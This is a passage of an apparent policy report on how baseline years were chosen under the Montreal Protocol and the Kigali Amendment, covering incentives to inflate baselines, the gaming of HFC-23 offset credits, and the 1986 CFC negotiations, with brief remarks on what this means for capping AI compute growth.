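# Choosing baseline years in the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment, with lessons for a cap on AI compute growth

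## What a baseline does in the ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They have changed it many times since. The Kigali Amendment, agreed in Rwanda in October 2016, extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not directly harm ozone but warm the climate. Of the treaty's 198 parties, 173 have ratified the amendment, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note from the UN Environment Programme.

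The treaty sets each country's limit as a percentage of what that country produced or consumed in specified years, rather than listing a tonnage for each country. The quantity from those years is the country's baseline, and the years are its baseline years. The choice of years therefore strongly affects how much each country may produce decades later.

### The chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For decades they were the standard refrigerants, and manufacturers also used them to blow foam, propel sprays and clean electronics. Halons are similar compounds that contain bromine and were used mostly in fire extinguishers. Both are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone.

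Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) came next. Their hydrogen makes most of the gas break down lower in the atmosphere, so a tonne of HCFC does much less damage to ozone than a tonne of CFC. It still does some, which is why HCFCs were only a stopgap. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded beyond ...*, the end of CFCs led to the temporary use of HCFCs, and the end of HCFCs led to the wide and lasting use of HFCs in air conditioning, refrigeration and foam.

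The last switch, from HCFCs to HFCs, was sometimes worse for the climate. UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* lists HCFC-22, a common air-conditioning gas, as having 1,810 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. R-410A, a widely used HFC refrigerant, is half HFC-32 (675 times) and half HFC-125 (3,500 times), which averages to about 2,088 times.

In 1990 the parties also extended the treaty to some rarer CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In 1992 they added methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers used to kill pests in soil.

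### What the limits count

The parties limited production and consumption of the gases rather than emissions, although the damage comes from gas that escapes into the air. According to the UNEP draft, they did this for HFCs because many uses have substitutes, and cutting off the supply works better than the emission controls of the UN climate treaties where users can switch to something else. Production and trade are also easier to count than emissions, because the gas comes out of a small number of factories and crosses borders through customs posts, but leaks out of millions of refrigerators and air conditioners over many years. The limits do not cover gas already in old equipment, which the same draft calls a major and growing source of emissions.

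"Consumption" has a special meaning here. In the 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 3* it is a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Gas counts toward a country's consumption even if nobody uses it. If a company imports a shipload in December and leaves it in a warehouse, the whole shipload counts toward that year's total. Production excludes gas that a country destroys and gas that factories use up entirely as a raw material for other chemicals. Countries that produce the gas face limits on both production and consumption, while other countries face only the consumption limit, which in practice is a limit on imports.

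Because a tonne of one gas can do far more harm than a tonne of another, the treaty weights tonnes before adding them up. For ozone-depleting substances, the weight is the ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) lists a weight of 0.6 for methyl bromide, so 100 tonnes of it count as 60. For HFCs, the weight is the warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, and the result is in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

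Suppose that in one year a country produces 100 tonnes of HFC-134a (weight 1,430), exports 20 tonnes of it, and imports 40 tonnes of HFC-32 (weight 675).

- Production: 100 × 1,430 = 143,000 tonnes CO2-equivalent
- Imports: 40 × 675 = 27,000
- Exports: 20 × 1,430 = 28,600
- Consumption: 143,000 + 27,000 − 28,600 = 141,400

The weighting lets companies choose among substances. Under a fixed limit, an importer who gives up one tonne of HFC-134a can bring in a little over two tonnes of HFC-32. Such exchanges are possible only within a group of substances, because countries add up each group separately. A country that is over its limit on CFCs cannot make up for it by cutting halons.

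The treaty fixes the weights. NOAA's 2022 update puts HFC-134a at 1,470, but countries still report it at 1,430. This is sensible, because otherwise a scientific revision would change countries' figures even if the amount of gas stayed the same.

### Freeze, reductions and Article 5

Once a country has its baseline, the rest is multiplication:

limit in a given year = percentage for that year × baseline

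The percentages come from a schedule in the treaty. The schedule usually opens with a freeze, a period at 100 per cent in which production or consumption may not exceed the baseline, and then steps down. Suppose the country above is a developing country in the larger of the two Kigali groups, and that its consumption of 141,400 tonnes is its whole baseline (a real HFC baseline also has a part that comes from HCFCs). Under UNEP's *Article 5*, the treaty's article on developing countries, its limits run as follows:

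| Years | Percentage | Limit (tonnes CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100 (freeze) | 141,400 |
| 2029–2034 | 90 | 127,260 |
| 2035–2039 | 70 | 98,980 |
| 2040–2044 | 50 | 70,700 |
| 2045 onwards | 20 | 28,280 |

Some schedules start with a cut instead of a freeze. Developed countries' first HFC limit, in 2019, was 90 per cent of their baseline, and UNEP's *Article 2J* lowers it to 15 per cent from 2036. The steepest first cut is in UNEP's *Article 2D*, which limited developed countries to 15 per cent of their carbon tetrachloride baseline in 1995.

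The percentages have proved much easier to change than the baseline. A CFC schedule from a 1990 meeting in London, summarised in UNEP (1992), required developed countries to halve their 1986 level by 1995 and reach zero by 2000. The parties later made these steps much stricter but kept 1986 as the baseline. The version now in force, in UNEP's *Article 2A*, requires a cut of 75 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1996.

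A baseline stops mattering once a country's limit falls to zero per cent of it. This has happened with CFCs everywhere, apart from any uses that the parties agree are essential. The HFC schedules end at 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline, so a country's HFC baseline will keep determining its limit for as long as the rule lasts.

Developing countries get more time. A developing country qualifies as an Article 5 party if its weighted consumption of CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. An Article 5 party could delay controls on the original chemicals by ten years to meet what the treaty calls its basic domestic needs. During the delay, it could not consume more than 0.3 kilograms per person, which is 15,000 weighted tonnes for a country of 50 million people. Its baseline for CFCs and halons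 is either that limit or its average consumption in the baseline years, whichever is lower.

The Kigali Amendment divides the Article 5 parties into two groups. Group 1 contains the large majority, including China. Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, hot countries where some of the alternatives to HFCs work less well. Group 2's freeze begins in 2028, four years after Group 1's. Among the developed countries, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan form a small subgroup with a slightly different baseline and looser early limits.

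### Past and future baseline years

A baseline is a past baseline if its years were over when the parties agreed the rule, and a future baseline if they were not. Almost all the limits in the treaty sort cleanly by this test. (Two minor groups of chemicals have no baseline, because the parties banned them outright.)

| Substances | Countries | Baseline | Year of agreement | Past or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
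| CFCs and halons | Developed | 1986 | 1987 | Past |
| CFCs and halons | Developing | Average of 1995–1997, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | 1987; separate production baseline 1997 | Future |
| Chemicals added in 1990 (other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform) | Developed | 1989 | 1990 | Past |
| Chemicals added in 1990 | Developing | Average of 1998–2000, or 0.2 kg per person if lower | 1990; production 1997 | Future |
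| HCFCs | Developed | 1989 HCFC level plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC level (for production, the average of this sum for production and for consumption) | 1992, changed 1995; production 1999 | Past |
| HCFCs | Developing | Average of 2009–2010 | 2007 | Future |
| Methyl bromide | Developed | 1991 | 1992 | Past |
| Methyl bromide | Developing | Average of 1995–1998 | 1995 | Future |
| HFCs | Developed | Average of 2011–2013 plus 15% of HCFC baseline (25% for the five-country subgroup) | 2016 | Past |
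| HFCs | Developing, Group 1 | Average of 2020–2022 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2016 | Future |
| HFCs | Developing, Group 2 | Average of 2024–2026 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2016 | Future |

Two of the HCFC entries replaced earlier ones. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered the CFC share in the developed countries' baseline from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent and made 2015 the HCFC baseline year for developing countries. In 2007 they replaced 2015 with the average of 2009 and 2010. Both of the developing countries' baselines were still in the future when the parties agreed to them.

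In the treaty's paperwork, "base year" can mean something other than the years used to set a baseline. In a report to the thirteenth meeting of the parties, UNEP uses it for the first year for which a country must report data. For CFCs in developing countries that year is 1986, although the baseline is the average of 1995 to 1997.

Countries got very different amounts of notice of future baselines. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 5* named 1995 to 1997, so developing countries knew their CFC baseline years more than seven years before they began. For HCFCs the notice was little more than a year. In September 1997, the parties set a separate baseline for CFC production in developing countries, using the same three years. Only a few months of that period remained, so it barely counts as a future baseline. At Kigali, Group 1 had a little over three years before its baseline years began, and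 Group 2 had a little over seven. Group 2's last baseline year, 2026, has not ended yet.

Developed countries have one exception, in the rules for exports. Their factories could keep making some of these chemicals for the basic domestic needs of developing countries after production for their own markets had to stop. In 1999 the parties set separate baselines for several of these exports. The baseline for the main CFCs was the average of 1995 to 1997, which had already passed. For the rarer CFCs, UNEP's *Article 2C* uses the average of 1998 to 2000, although 2000 had not yet begun.

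With that exception, every limit on developed countries uses baseline years that were already over, so the figures could be changed only by misreporting, while every limit on developing countries uses years in which output could still rise. The choice would matter even if no producer raised output to get a higher baseline, because later years give larger numbers in a growing market. According to the UNEP draft, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. At that pace, a market grows by 46 to 75 per cent in four years, which is the gap between the Group 1 and Group 2 baseline years. A limit on the growth of AI compute would require the same choice between a past and a future reference period, whether it counted installed chip capacity or the operations companies run to train and use AI models.

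## What an extra tonne in a baseline year is worth

From October 2016, every country in Kigali's Group 1 knew that its HFC output in 2020, 2021 and 2022 would go into its baseline. Suppose one of them produced an extra tonne of HFCs, measured in CO2-equivalent, in 2021. The baseline is the average of the three years, so it rises by a third of a tonne. Each later limit is a percentage of the baseline, so it rises too. The limit for 2030, for instance, is 90 per cent of the baseline, so it goes up by 0.3 tonnes.

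Over the whole schedule the gain is:

extra allowance = sum of the yearly percentages ÷ number of baseline years

The steps below come from the treaty text that the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published as *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). A year at 100 per cent of the baseline counts as one, and a year at 50 per cent counts as half.

| Group 1 | Years × percentage | Group 2 | Years × percentage |
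|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 5 × 100% = 5.0 | 2028–2031 | 4 × 100% = 4.0 |
| 2029–2034 | 6 × 90% = 5.4 | 2032–2036 | 5 × 90% = 4.5 |
| 2035–2039 | 5 × 70% = 3.5 | 2037–2041 | 5 × 80% = 4.0 |
| 2040–2044 | 5 × 50% = 2.5 | 2042–2046 | 5 × 70% = 3.5 |
| Sum | 16.4 | Sum | 16.0 |
| Divided by 3 | about 5.5 | Divided by 3 | about 5.3 |

One extra tonne in a baseline year therefore gives a Group 1 country about 5.5 tonnes of extra allowance by the end of 2044, and a Group 2 country about 5.3 tonnes by the end of 2046. The gain then grows slowly. Once the limit is at its final 20 per cent of the baseline, a Group 1 country gains one more tonne every 15 years.

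Extra production after the baseline years doesn't raise the baseline, so a developed country gained nothing by making an extra tonne of HFCs in 2017. The HCFC part of the developing countries' baseline was also already fixed, so only the HFC part could still be inflated.

Averaging over three years helps less than it might seem to. An extra tonne would yield 16.4 tonnes under a single-year baseline, compared with 5.5 when it is added in one year of three. But a producer that adds a tonne in all three years still raises the baseline by a full tonne, although it bears the cost three times.

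The value of an extra tonne also depends on the gas, because the treaty weights each gas by its warming effect. One tonne of HFC-125 (weight 3,500) made in 2021 yields about 19,100 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in later allowance, enough to cover 28 tonnes of HFC-32 (weight 675). A producer who wanted to inflate a baseline would therefore make whichever gas had the most warming effect per dollar.

### What makes the extra tonne worth less

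The figure of 5.5 tonnes gives the same weight to an allowance in 2044 as to one in 2024, but few companies would value them equally. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the 5.5 tonnes are worth about 2.1 tonnes in 2021, and at 5 per cent about 3.2.

An extra tonne is worth even less to a country with headroom under its limit. The limits apply to each twelve-month period separately, so the country cannot save unused allowance for a later year. If its limit starts to bind only in 2035, when it drops to 70 per cent of the baseline, the extra allowance before then is useless. That leaves 2 tonnes, or less than 0.4 after discounting at 10 per cent.

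The producer has to weigh this gain against the loss on gas that nobody wanted. At a 10 per cent discount rate, if the limit binds from the start, the extra tonne pays when the profit on a later tonne of allowance is at least about half of today's loss. If the limit binds only from 2035, that profit has to be about 2.7 times the loss. The full loss can be larger, because surplus gas also lowers the price of everything else the producer sells. Chinese producers accepted losses on HFCs in 2020–2022. But a company that already has buyers for the gas gets the larger baseline for free.

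A producer also has to believe that the rule will hold. If it thinks there is an even chance that baseline-year output will count, an extra tonne is worth half as much to it. The parties could also tighten the later steps, as they did for CFCs.

Finally, a plant already running at full capacity cannot make more without new equipment. According to UNEP OzonAction, the treaty's financial help with conversion does not cover capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in Group 1 or after 1 January 2024 in Group 2. Each date is the first day of the group's baseline years, so a company that built a factory to raise the baseline would later have to convert or close it at its own expense.

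### The country's incentive and the company's

All of this applies to countries, because the treaty sets limits for them and leaves governments to control companies. A country that produces well below its limit has no use for a higher one, but its companies may still badly want one, depending on how the government divides the limit into quotas.

Suppose a country has two producers, A and B, which each sell 45 tonnes a year. The national limit is 100 tonnes, 10 more than buyers want in total. The government announces that it will divide the limit in proportion to each company's output in upcoming reference years.

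| Case | A's output | B's output | National limit | A's quota | B's quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adds output | 45 | 45 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A adds 30 tonnes | 75 | 45 | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Both add 30 tonnes | 75 | 75 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A adds 30 tonnes, which also raise the limit | 75 | 45 | 130 | 81.25 | 48.75 |

In the second case B may sell only 37.5 tonnes a year, although it has customers for 45, and A sells them the other 7.5. The country gains nothing, and its headroom is still 10 tonnes. Either company risks losing sales this way if it alone holds back. If B therefore adds 30 tonnes as well, the quotas return to 50 each, and both companies have paid for 30 tonnes a year that nobody wanted.

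The last case is closer to Kigali, where the same output also counts toward the national baseline. A's extra production enlarges the total, and B keeps a quota above its sales. The fight over shares is therefore harsher when the national limit is already fixed. A past baseline removes the country's reason to produce more, but companies still have one if the government divides the limit according to their output in future years. The government can remove that reason by using past years for the companies too, or by auctioning the quotas.

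### The HFC-23 credits

Chemical companies have faced a similar counting rule before, under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent it kept out of the air, and buyers in developed countries could use the credits to meet their targets. Many of the credits went to factories that made HCFC-22, the air-conditioning gas. Making HCFC-22 always produces some HFC-23, an unwanted by-product and a very strong greenhouse gas, which the factories could capture and burn.

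The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning it earned 11,700 credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), a discussion paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the scheme had issued 540 million credits to 19 of these projects by July 2015. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at under €1 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008.

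Suppose a factory produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Each tonne of HCFC-22 then earns it 351 credits. Even at €10 each, those credits bring in more than €3,000 in profit before tax, and they could be worth more than the HCFC-22. Although China taxed the credit revenue at 65 per cent, every eligible plant still joined.

A plant could earn more credits by making more HCFC-22, or by running its process so that each tonne produced more by-product. The scheme's regulators foresaw both and capped each plant's creditable HCFC-22 at its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. They also capped the by-product ratio at 3 per cent or the plant's lowest annual ratio in that period, whichever was lower.

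These caps were also baselines, and the output cap was generous. It used the highest year instead of an average, so an extra tonne in that year raised the cap by a full tonne for every year of crediting. That meant 7 tonnes over a seven-year crediting period, or 21 if the plant renewed twice. The ratio cap was harder to exploit because it used the lowest figure on record, which a plant could not raise later.

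Munnings and colleagues point out that the regulators announced the scheme in 2003 but counted output through 2004, which gave managers a year or more to inflate their caps. They advise regulators not to announce such a scheme while companies can still change the baseline. However, the output cap appeared only in the third version of the rules, in 2005. In 2004, managers could expect credits, but they may not have known that their output that year would help set their caps.

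#### How the plants ran

The evidence is better for the period after crediting began. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to the regulators, used 163 monitoring reports from the projects. At 11 plants the by-product ratio stayed at or just above the cap, although at most plants it had varied much more before. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its creditable amount, then cut output or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

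Two plants used up their creditable output early and then could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 in that period. At the Changshu Haike plant in China, the ratio averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, compared with 1.64 to 1.87 per cent in 2002–2004. Two plants are a small sample, but the timing strongly suggests that both had been producing extra HFC-23 to earn credits.

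In the peer-reviewed article *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Like the campaigners, he used the records of registered projects, so his article is not an independent check on their figures.

The scheme's technical advisers were more cautious. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* counted twelve plants that stopped production at the cap, six that went past it and two that stayed below. It noted that the ratio varies with a plant's load and the age of its catalyst, and that every plant has some reason to limit the by-product because it wastes fluorine. But the panel's chart shows Changshu Haike's output within its usual range during the five clean months,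 so load does not explain the drop there. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, also defended the method. This report relies mainly on a critic, the Environmental Investigation Agency, for its account of that defence. EIA (2010) accused the bank of dismissing all the evidence of abuse.

The change was more abrupt at Russian plants in Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for developed countries. In a 2015 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas. In 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their documents and then raised gas generation to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the main product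 did not rise to match, which makes higher demand an unlikely cause. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud, only point to the timing. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the charge.

#### How much the inflation amounted to

Munnings and colleagues tried to measure the net effect at 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, between 2006 and 2013. They compared the plants' actual caps with those the same rules would have produced if output had grown from its 2002 level as forecast. The actual caps allowed credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23, 9 to 14 per cent more than the forecasts implied. Some of the excess may be due to ordinary growth, since the main forecast had HCFC-22 output in all developing countries growing by 26,000 tonnes a year, and China's alone grew by 40,000 to 50,000.

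They also found an effect in the other direction. The caps stayed flat for years while the plants' emissions would probably have grown, so plants destroyed some gas without credit. In the middle scenario, the two effects almost cancel, because plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes that they would not have emitted anyway and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. Across all scenarios, the result ranges from a net increase of 147 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to a net cut of 555 million. If the middle figure is right, a strict rule offset the producers' gains, but Schneider's finding about how they ran their plants still stands.

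#### Why a credit is not a baseline

A credit is a much stronger incentive than a larger baseline. The plant itself received the credit soon after destroying the gas, and could sell the credit. A larger baseline belongs to a country, takes effect years later, and has value only if the limit binds or the government turns it into quotas. The HFC-23 case is good evidence that producers in this industry will run their plants to suit a counting rule when it pays enough, but it doesn't show how much they would do for a larger baseline.

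The regulator's position also differs. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, models the scheme as a game with two moves. First a company decides whether to start a project that is profitable only with credits, and then the scheme's board decides whether to issue them. The board would prefer that the project had never started, and it can threaten to refuse the credits. But once the plant is running, the company will release the gas if the board refuses, so the board does better to issue them. The company knows this and goes ahead. Calel finds that repeating the game does not solve the problem, and that even a board with perfect information about the plant would issue the credits.

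Later events fit his argument. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and global HFC-23 emissions soon exceeded their level before the scheme, according to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*. A regulator setting a baseline does not face this threat, because excluding suspicious output from the baseline releases no gas.

China later paid its plants far less for destroying HFC-23. IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024) records a subsidy of 4 yuan per tonne of CO2-equivalent in 2014, falling to 1 yuan in 2019, and a ban on direct emissions from September 2021. The Kigali Amendment sets no phase-down schedule for HFC-23 but requires countries to destroy the by-product as far as practicable, so making more of it only increases the amount a plant has to destroy.

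## Choosing a past year: 1986 for CFCs and halons

Governments first met to negotiate a CFC protocol in Geneva in December 1986, when the year that became the baseline was nearly over. They chose 1986 as the baseline during the next nine months. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) describes the state of the talks at the third session, held in Geneva from 27 to 30 April 1987.

### Three proposals with the same year

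In April, Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, proposed a freeze at 1986 levels starting in 1990, followed by cuts of 20 per cent every two years until production reached zero in 2000. The United States also wanted a freeze at 1986 levels, covering CFCs and halons together, with later cuts tied to reviews of the science. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, offered a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, then a single automatic cut of 20 per cent, but only for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used CFCs.

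The baseline year was not yet final. Tolba's draft of the control article put 1986 in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed on. A separate text on the formula froze production and imports at 1986 levels without brackets, but offered a choice between 1986 and 1990 as the baseline for the later cuts in consumption. Negotiators could therefore still have chosen a future year less than five months before the signing.

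The four extra years would have mattered even if nobody had tried to inflate the baseline. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987), from earlier that month, assumed that use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would grow by about 3 per cent a year until the end of the century. At that rate, a 1990 baseline would have been about 13 per cent higher than a 1986 baseline.

By the summer the Americans were no longer discussing the baseline year, and may never have done so. The National Security Archive (2024), which published declassified White House records, reports that in June President Reagan instructed his negotiators to seek a freeze at 1986 levels for CFCs and halons. His officials had been arguing about the science and about a further cut of 30 per cent. In an oral history from ADST, a US association that records diplomats' memories, the deputy to the chief US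 negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalls that Benedick spent most of his time at the final talks in Montreal arguing about the size of the cuts and the year by which countries had to make them. Those two numbers were still blank in the control article, so the negotiators had probably settled the baseline year by then.

### What the Soviet Union asked for

At the end of the April session, the Soviet expert reminded the others that his country had asked in February for the protocol not to mention 1986 and to refer only to "the appropriate years after the entry into force of the protocol". UNEP records no reason for the request and no reply.

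The wording is ambiguous because it could refer to the dates of the cuts. But the April draft already counted those dates from entry into force, and its control article used 1986 only as the reference level for the freeze and the cuts. If the parties had removed 1986, they would have needed another reference year, which under the Soviet wording would have come after the treaty began.

The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989. If 1989 had been the baseline year, producers would have had more than 15 months to prepare between the signing and the start of that year, and then 12 months in which every extra tonne would have raised their baseline. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by 7.7 per cent from 1986 to 1987, and three years of growth at that rate would alone have put 1989 output about 25 per cent above the 1986 level.

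An extra tonne would also have been worth a lot. The 1987 schedule held developed countries at 100 per cent of the baseline from July 1989, 80 per cent from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. With a single baseline year, one extra tonne yields:

(4 years × 100%) + (5 years × 80%) = 8 tonnes by mid-1998

After that it yields half a tonne every year, with no end date. Under Kigali, Group 1's extra tonne yields about 5.5 tonnes by 2044. The parties later shortened the CFC schedule, so the real gain would have been smaller, but producers in 1987 could not have counted on that.

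Tying the baseline to entry into force would also have let the largest consumers ratify late and so move the baseline to a later year, when consumption would probably have been higher. The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

The Soviet Union had a clear interest in a later baseline year because its five-year plan included new CFC plants, according to *The Montreal Protocol*, a law review comment (Ogden 1988). A 1986 baseline would exclude output from plants that were still unfinished that year.

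### Did negotiators choose 1986 to prevent cheating?

In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) writes that the parties chose 1986 to avoid cheating. He cites page 83 of *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick's history of the talks, and page 225 of *Environment and Statecraft*, by the economist Scott Barrett. But he paraphrases them instead of quoting, and he mistakenly calls 1986 the first year for cutting emissions, when it was the year from which the parties measured later cuts. His sentence is therefore weak evidence of what the negotiators intended.

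The April record doesn't support him either. Tolba, the United States and the EC all explained why they wanted a freeze, but none of them gave a reason for the baseline year.

A simpler explanation is that 1986 was the last complete year. Tolba first said he wanted to freeze production "at current levels", and then gave 1986 as the level. The scientists who compared ozone models that month assumed a freeze at the 1986 level "or at another similar level", as UNEP put it. Tolba and the scientists both seem to have used 1986 to mean the present.

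Data for 1986 were not yet complete. The production table that scientists prepared for the April session gave approximate figures for 1985, and the draft let governments report estimates for 1986 where they had no actual figures. Still, data for an earlier year would have been harder to get. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) could find national production figures from before 1986 only for the United States.

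The two largest producers also gave up little by accepting 1986. CFC-11 and CFC-12 output grew by less than 2 per cent in 1987 in both the United States and the EC, so a baseline one year later would have given them almost no extra allowance. They could not have known the 1987 totals in April, but neither was expanding fast enough to need a later year.

Negotiators may have chosen 1986 partly to prevent producers from inflating the baseline, and Benedick was in a position to know. But the April documents support a more ordinary reason, that negotiators wanted to freeze production where it stood and so took the most recent full year. Whatever they intended, the choice stopped producers from raising the baseline after they learned the rule.

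Choosing a past year did not prevent false reporting. Ogden wrote in 1988 that manufacturers had an incentive to exaggerate their 1986 output, because limits on supply would raise prices, and that the treaty had no penalty for an inaccurate baseline. Outsiders could not check the figures because UNEP kept countries' reports confidential, according to McDonald's 1989 study for the US Department of Energy, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*. For the Soviet Union, McDonald had to use an estimate from 1975.

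### Whether producers saw the baseline coming

Choosing a past year prevents producers from inflating their baselines only if they did not guess the year in time. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to negotiate a binding treaty in 1987. A company that expected a limit based on recent output could have raised production in 1985 and 1986.

Auffhammer and colleagues looked for signs that producers were competing for a larger baseline. They modelled the industry as a game between two players, the United States and the rest of the world, which in their data meant mainly the EC and Japan. Each player's output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 depended on the other's output, its own GDP (a measure of demand) and the oil price (a measure of costs). They let each player's response to the other differ between 1958–1974, 1975–1982 and 1983–1987. If both were competing for a larger baseline, one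 would expect them to become more aggressive in the last period, matching each other's increases more strongly than before.

The economists report that the two players behaved differently and that the net effect was higher world output. This is weak evidence of baseline inflation. The last period contains only five annual figures, and one is for 1987, when extra output could no longer raise a 1986 baseline. The model also treats the EC and Japan as a single decision-maker, and the economists say they did not formally test the theories of why producers might act early.

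The timing also weakens the case that companies raised output to get a higher baseline. Output began rising in 1983, two years before the Vienna meeting, and McDonald attributes the growth mainly to new uses and to demand in other countries. American and European producers were still resisting controls until late in 1986. Companies can prepare for a limit while lobbying against it, but they had little reason to expect that 1986 would be the baseline year.

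Producers had even less reason to inflate their 1986 output of halons. In April 1987, Tolba was still saying that delegations needed more discussion before they could decide whether to limit halons. A producer trying to raise its baseline would have had to foresee in 1986 that halons would be limited and that 1986 would be the baseline year.

### CFC output after 1986

McDonald gives these figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12, in thousands of tonnes. They cover the mainly American, European and Japanese companies that reported to the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, and leave out countries such as China and the Soviet Union. The last column shows the cut that would have been needed to return each to its 1986 level.

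| Producers | 1986 | 1987 | Growth | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 372 | 376 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| United States | 238 | 242 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Other | 139 | 189 | 36.0% | 26.5% |
| Total | 749 | 807 | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The freeze on CFCs began on 1 July 1989. McDonald's report came out that October, but its production figures stop at 1987.

No country's baseline includes 1987, so this growth gave no one a larger allowance. Early in the year, while the draft still included 1990 for consumption, some producers may have hoped it would, but they could not after the signing in September. Output rose anyway because customers wanted the gas. EC foam makers alone used 12.8 per cent more CFC-11 and CFC-12 than the year before. A jump in output during a baseline year is therefore poor evidence of baseline inflation unless one can rule out demand as the cause.

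Making more gas before July 1989 could not raise the baseline, but producers could still gain from it. The limits did not apply to gas made before the freeze, so a company could store it and sell it later at a higher price. A past baseline does not prevent this, but shortening the time between the agreement and the first limit reduces it. That time was 21 months for CFCs and more than four years for halons, whose freeze began only in 1992.

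### Who lost by a past year

A past baseline is hardest on countries and companies that are expanding. Suppose two countries each produced 100 tonnes in 1986. One stays at 100, while the other grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches 133 tonnes in 1989. Under the freeze, the first country can keep producing as before, but the second has to cut its output by a quarter. In McDonald's table, the producers outside the EC and the United States were like the second country. Some of their plants were probably in developing countries, which did not face the freeze for another ten years, but others were in Japan, which had no such delay.

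Halon users faced a similar problem if the American forecasts were right. UNEP's modellers used scenarios in which halon use grew by 11.6 per cent a year from 1985 to 1990, which would put 1990 use about 55 per cent above the 1986 level. A freeze at the 1986 level would then mean a cut of more than a third from 1990 use. However, Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, described halon production as fairly steady, and European industry representatives disputed the scenarios' growth rates.

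The baseline also penalised countries that had acted early. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so its 1986 figure already excluded them. In the EC, aerosols still accounted for just over half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that members used in 1986 (136,248 of 259,250 tonnes). The EC could therefore have met the 50 per cent cut in these two gases by giving up spray cans, for which cheap alternatives already existed, while American companies had to start with refrigeration, foam and solvents. A baseline from before 1978 would have given the United States credit for its ban but left fast-growing countries even worse off.

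Older baseline years give producers less chance to anticipate them, but a growing country loses more. The CFC baseline year ended less than nine months before the Montreal Protocol was signed, while developed countries' 2011–2013 HFC baseline ended almost three years before the Kigali Amendment was adopted.

### Plants already under construction

The parties softened the effect for some countries that were still building. Article 2, paragraph 6, of the Montreal Protocol lets a country outside Article 5 add the output of certain unfinished plants to its 1986 production. The conditions are:

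- the plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day of the signing;
- national legislation provided for it before 1 January 1987;
- the country completed it by 31 December 1990;
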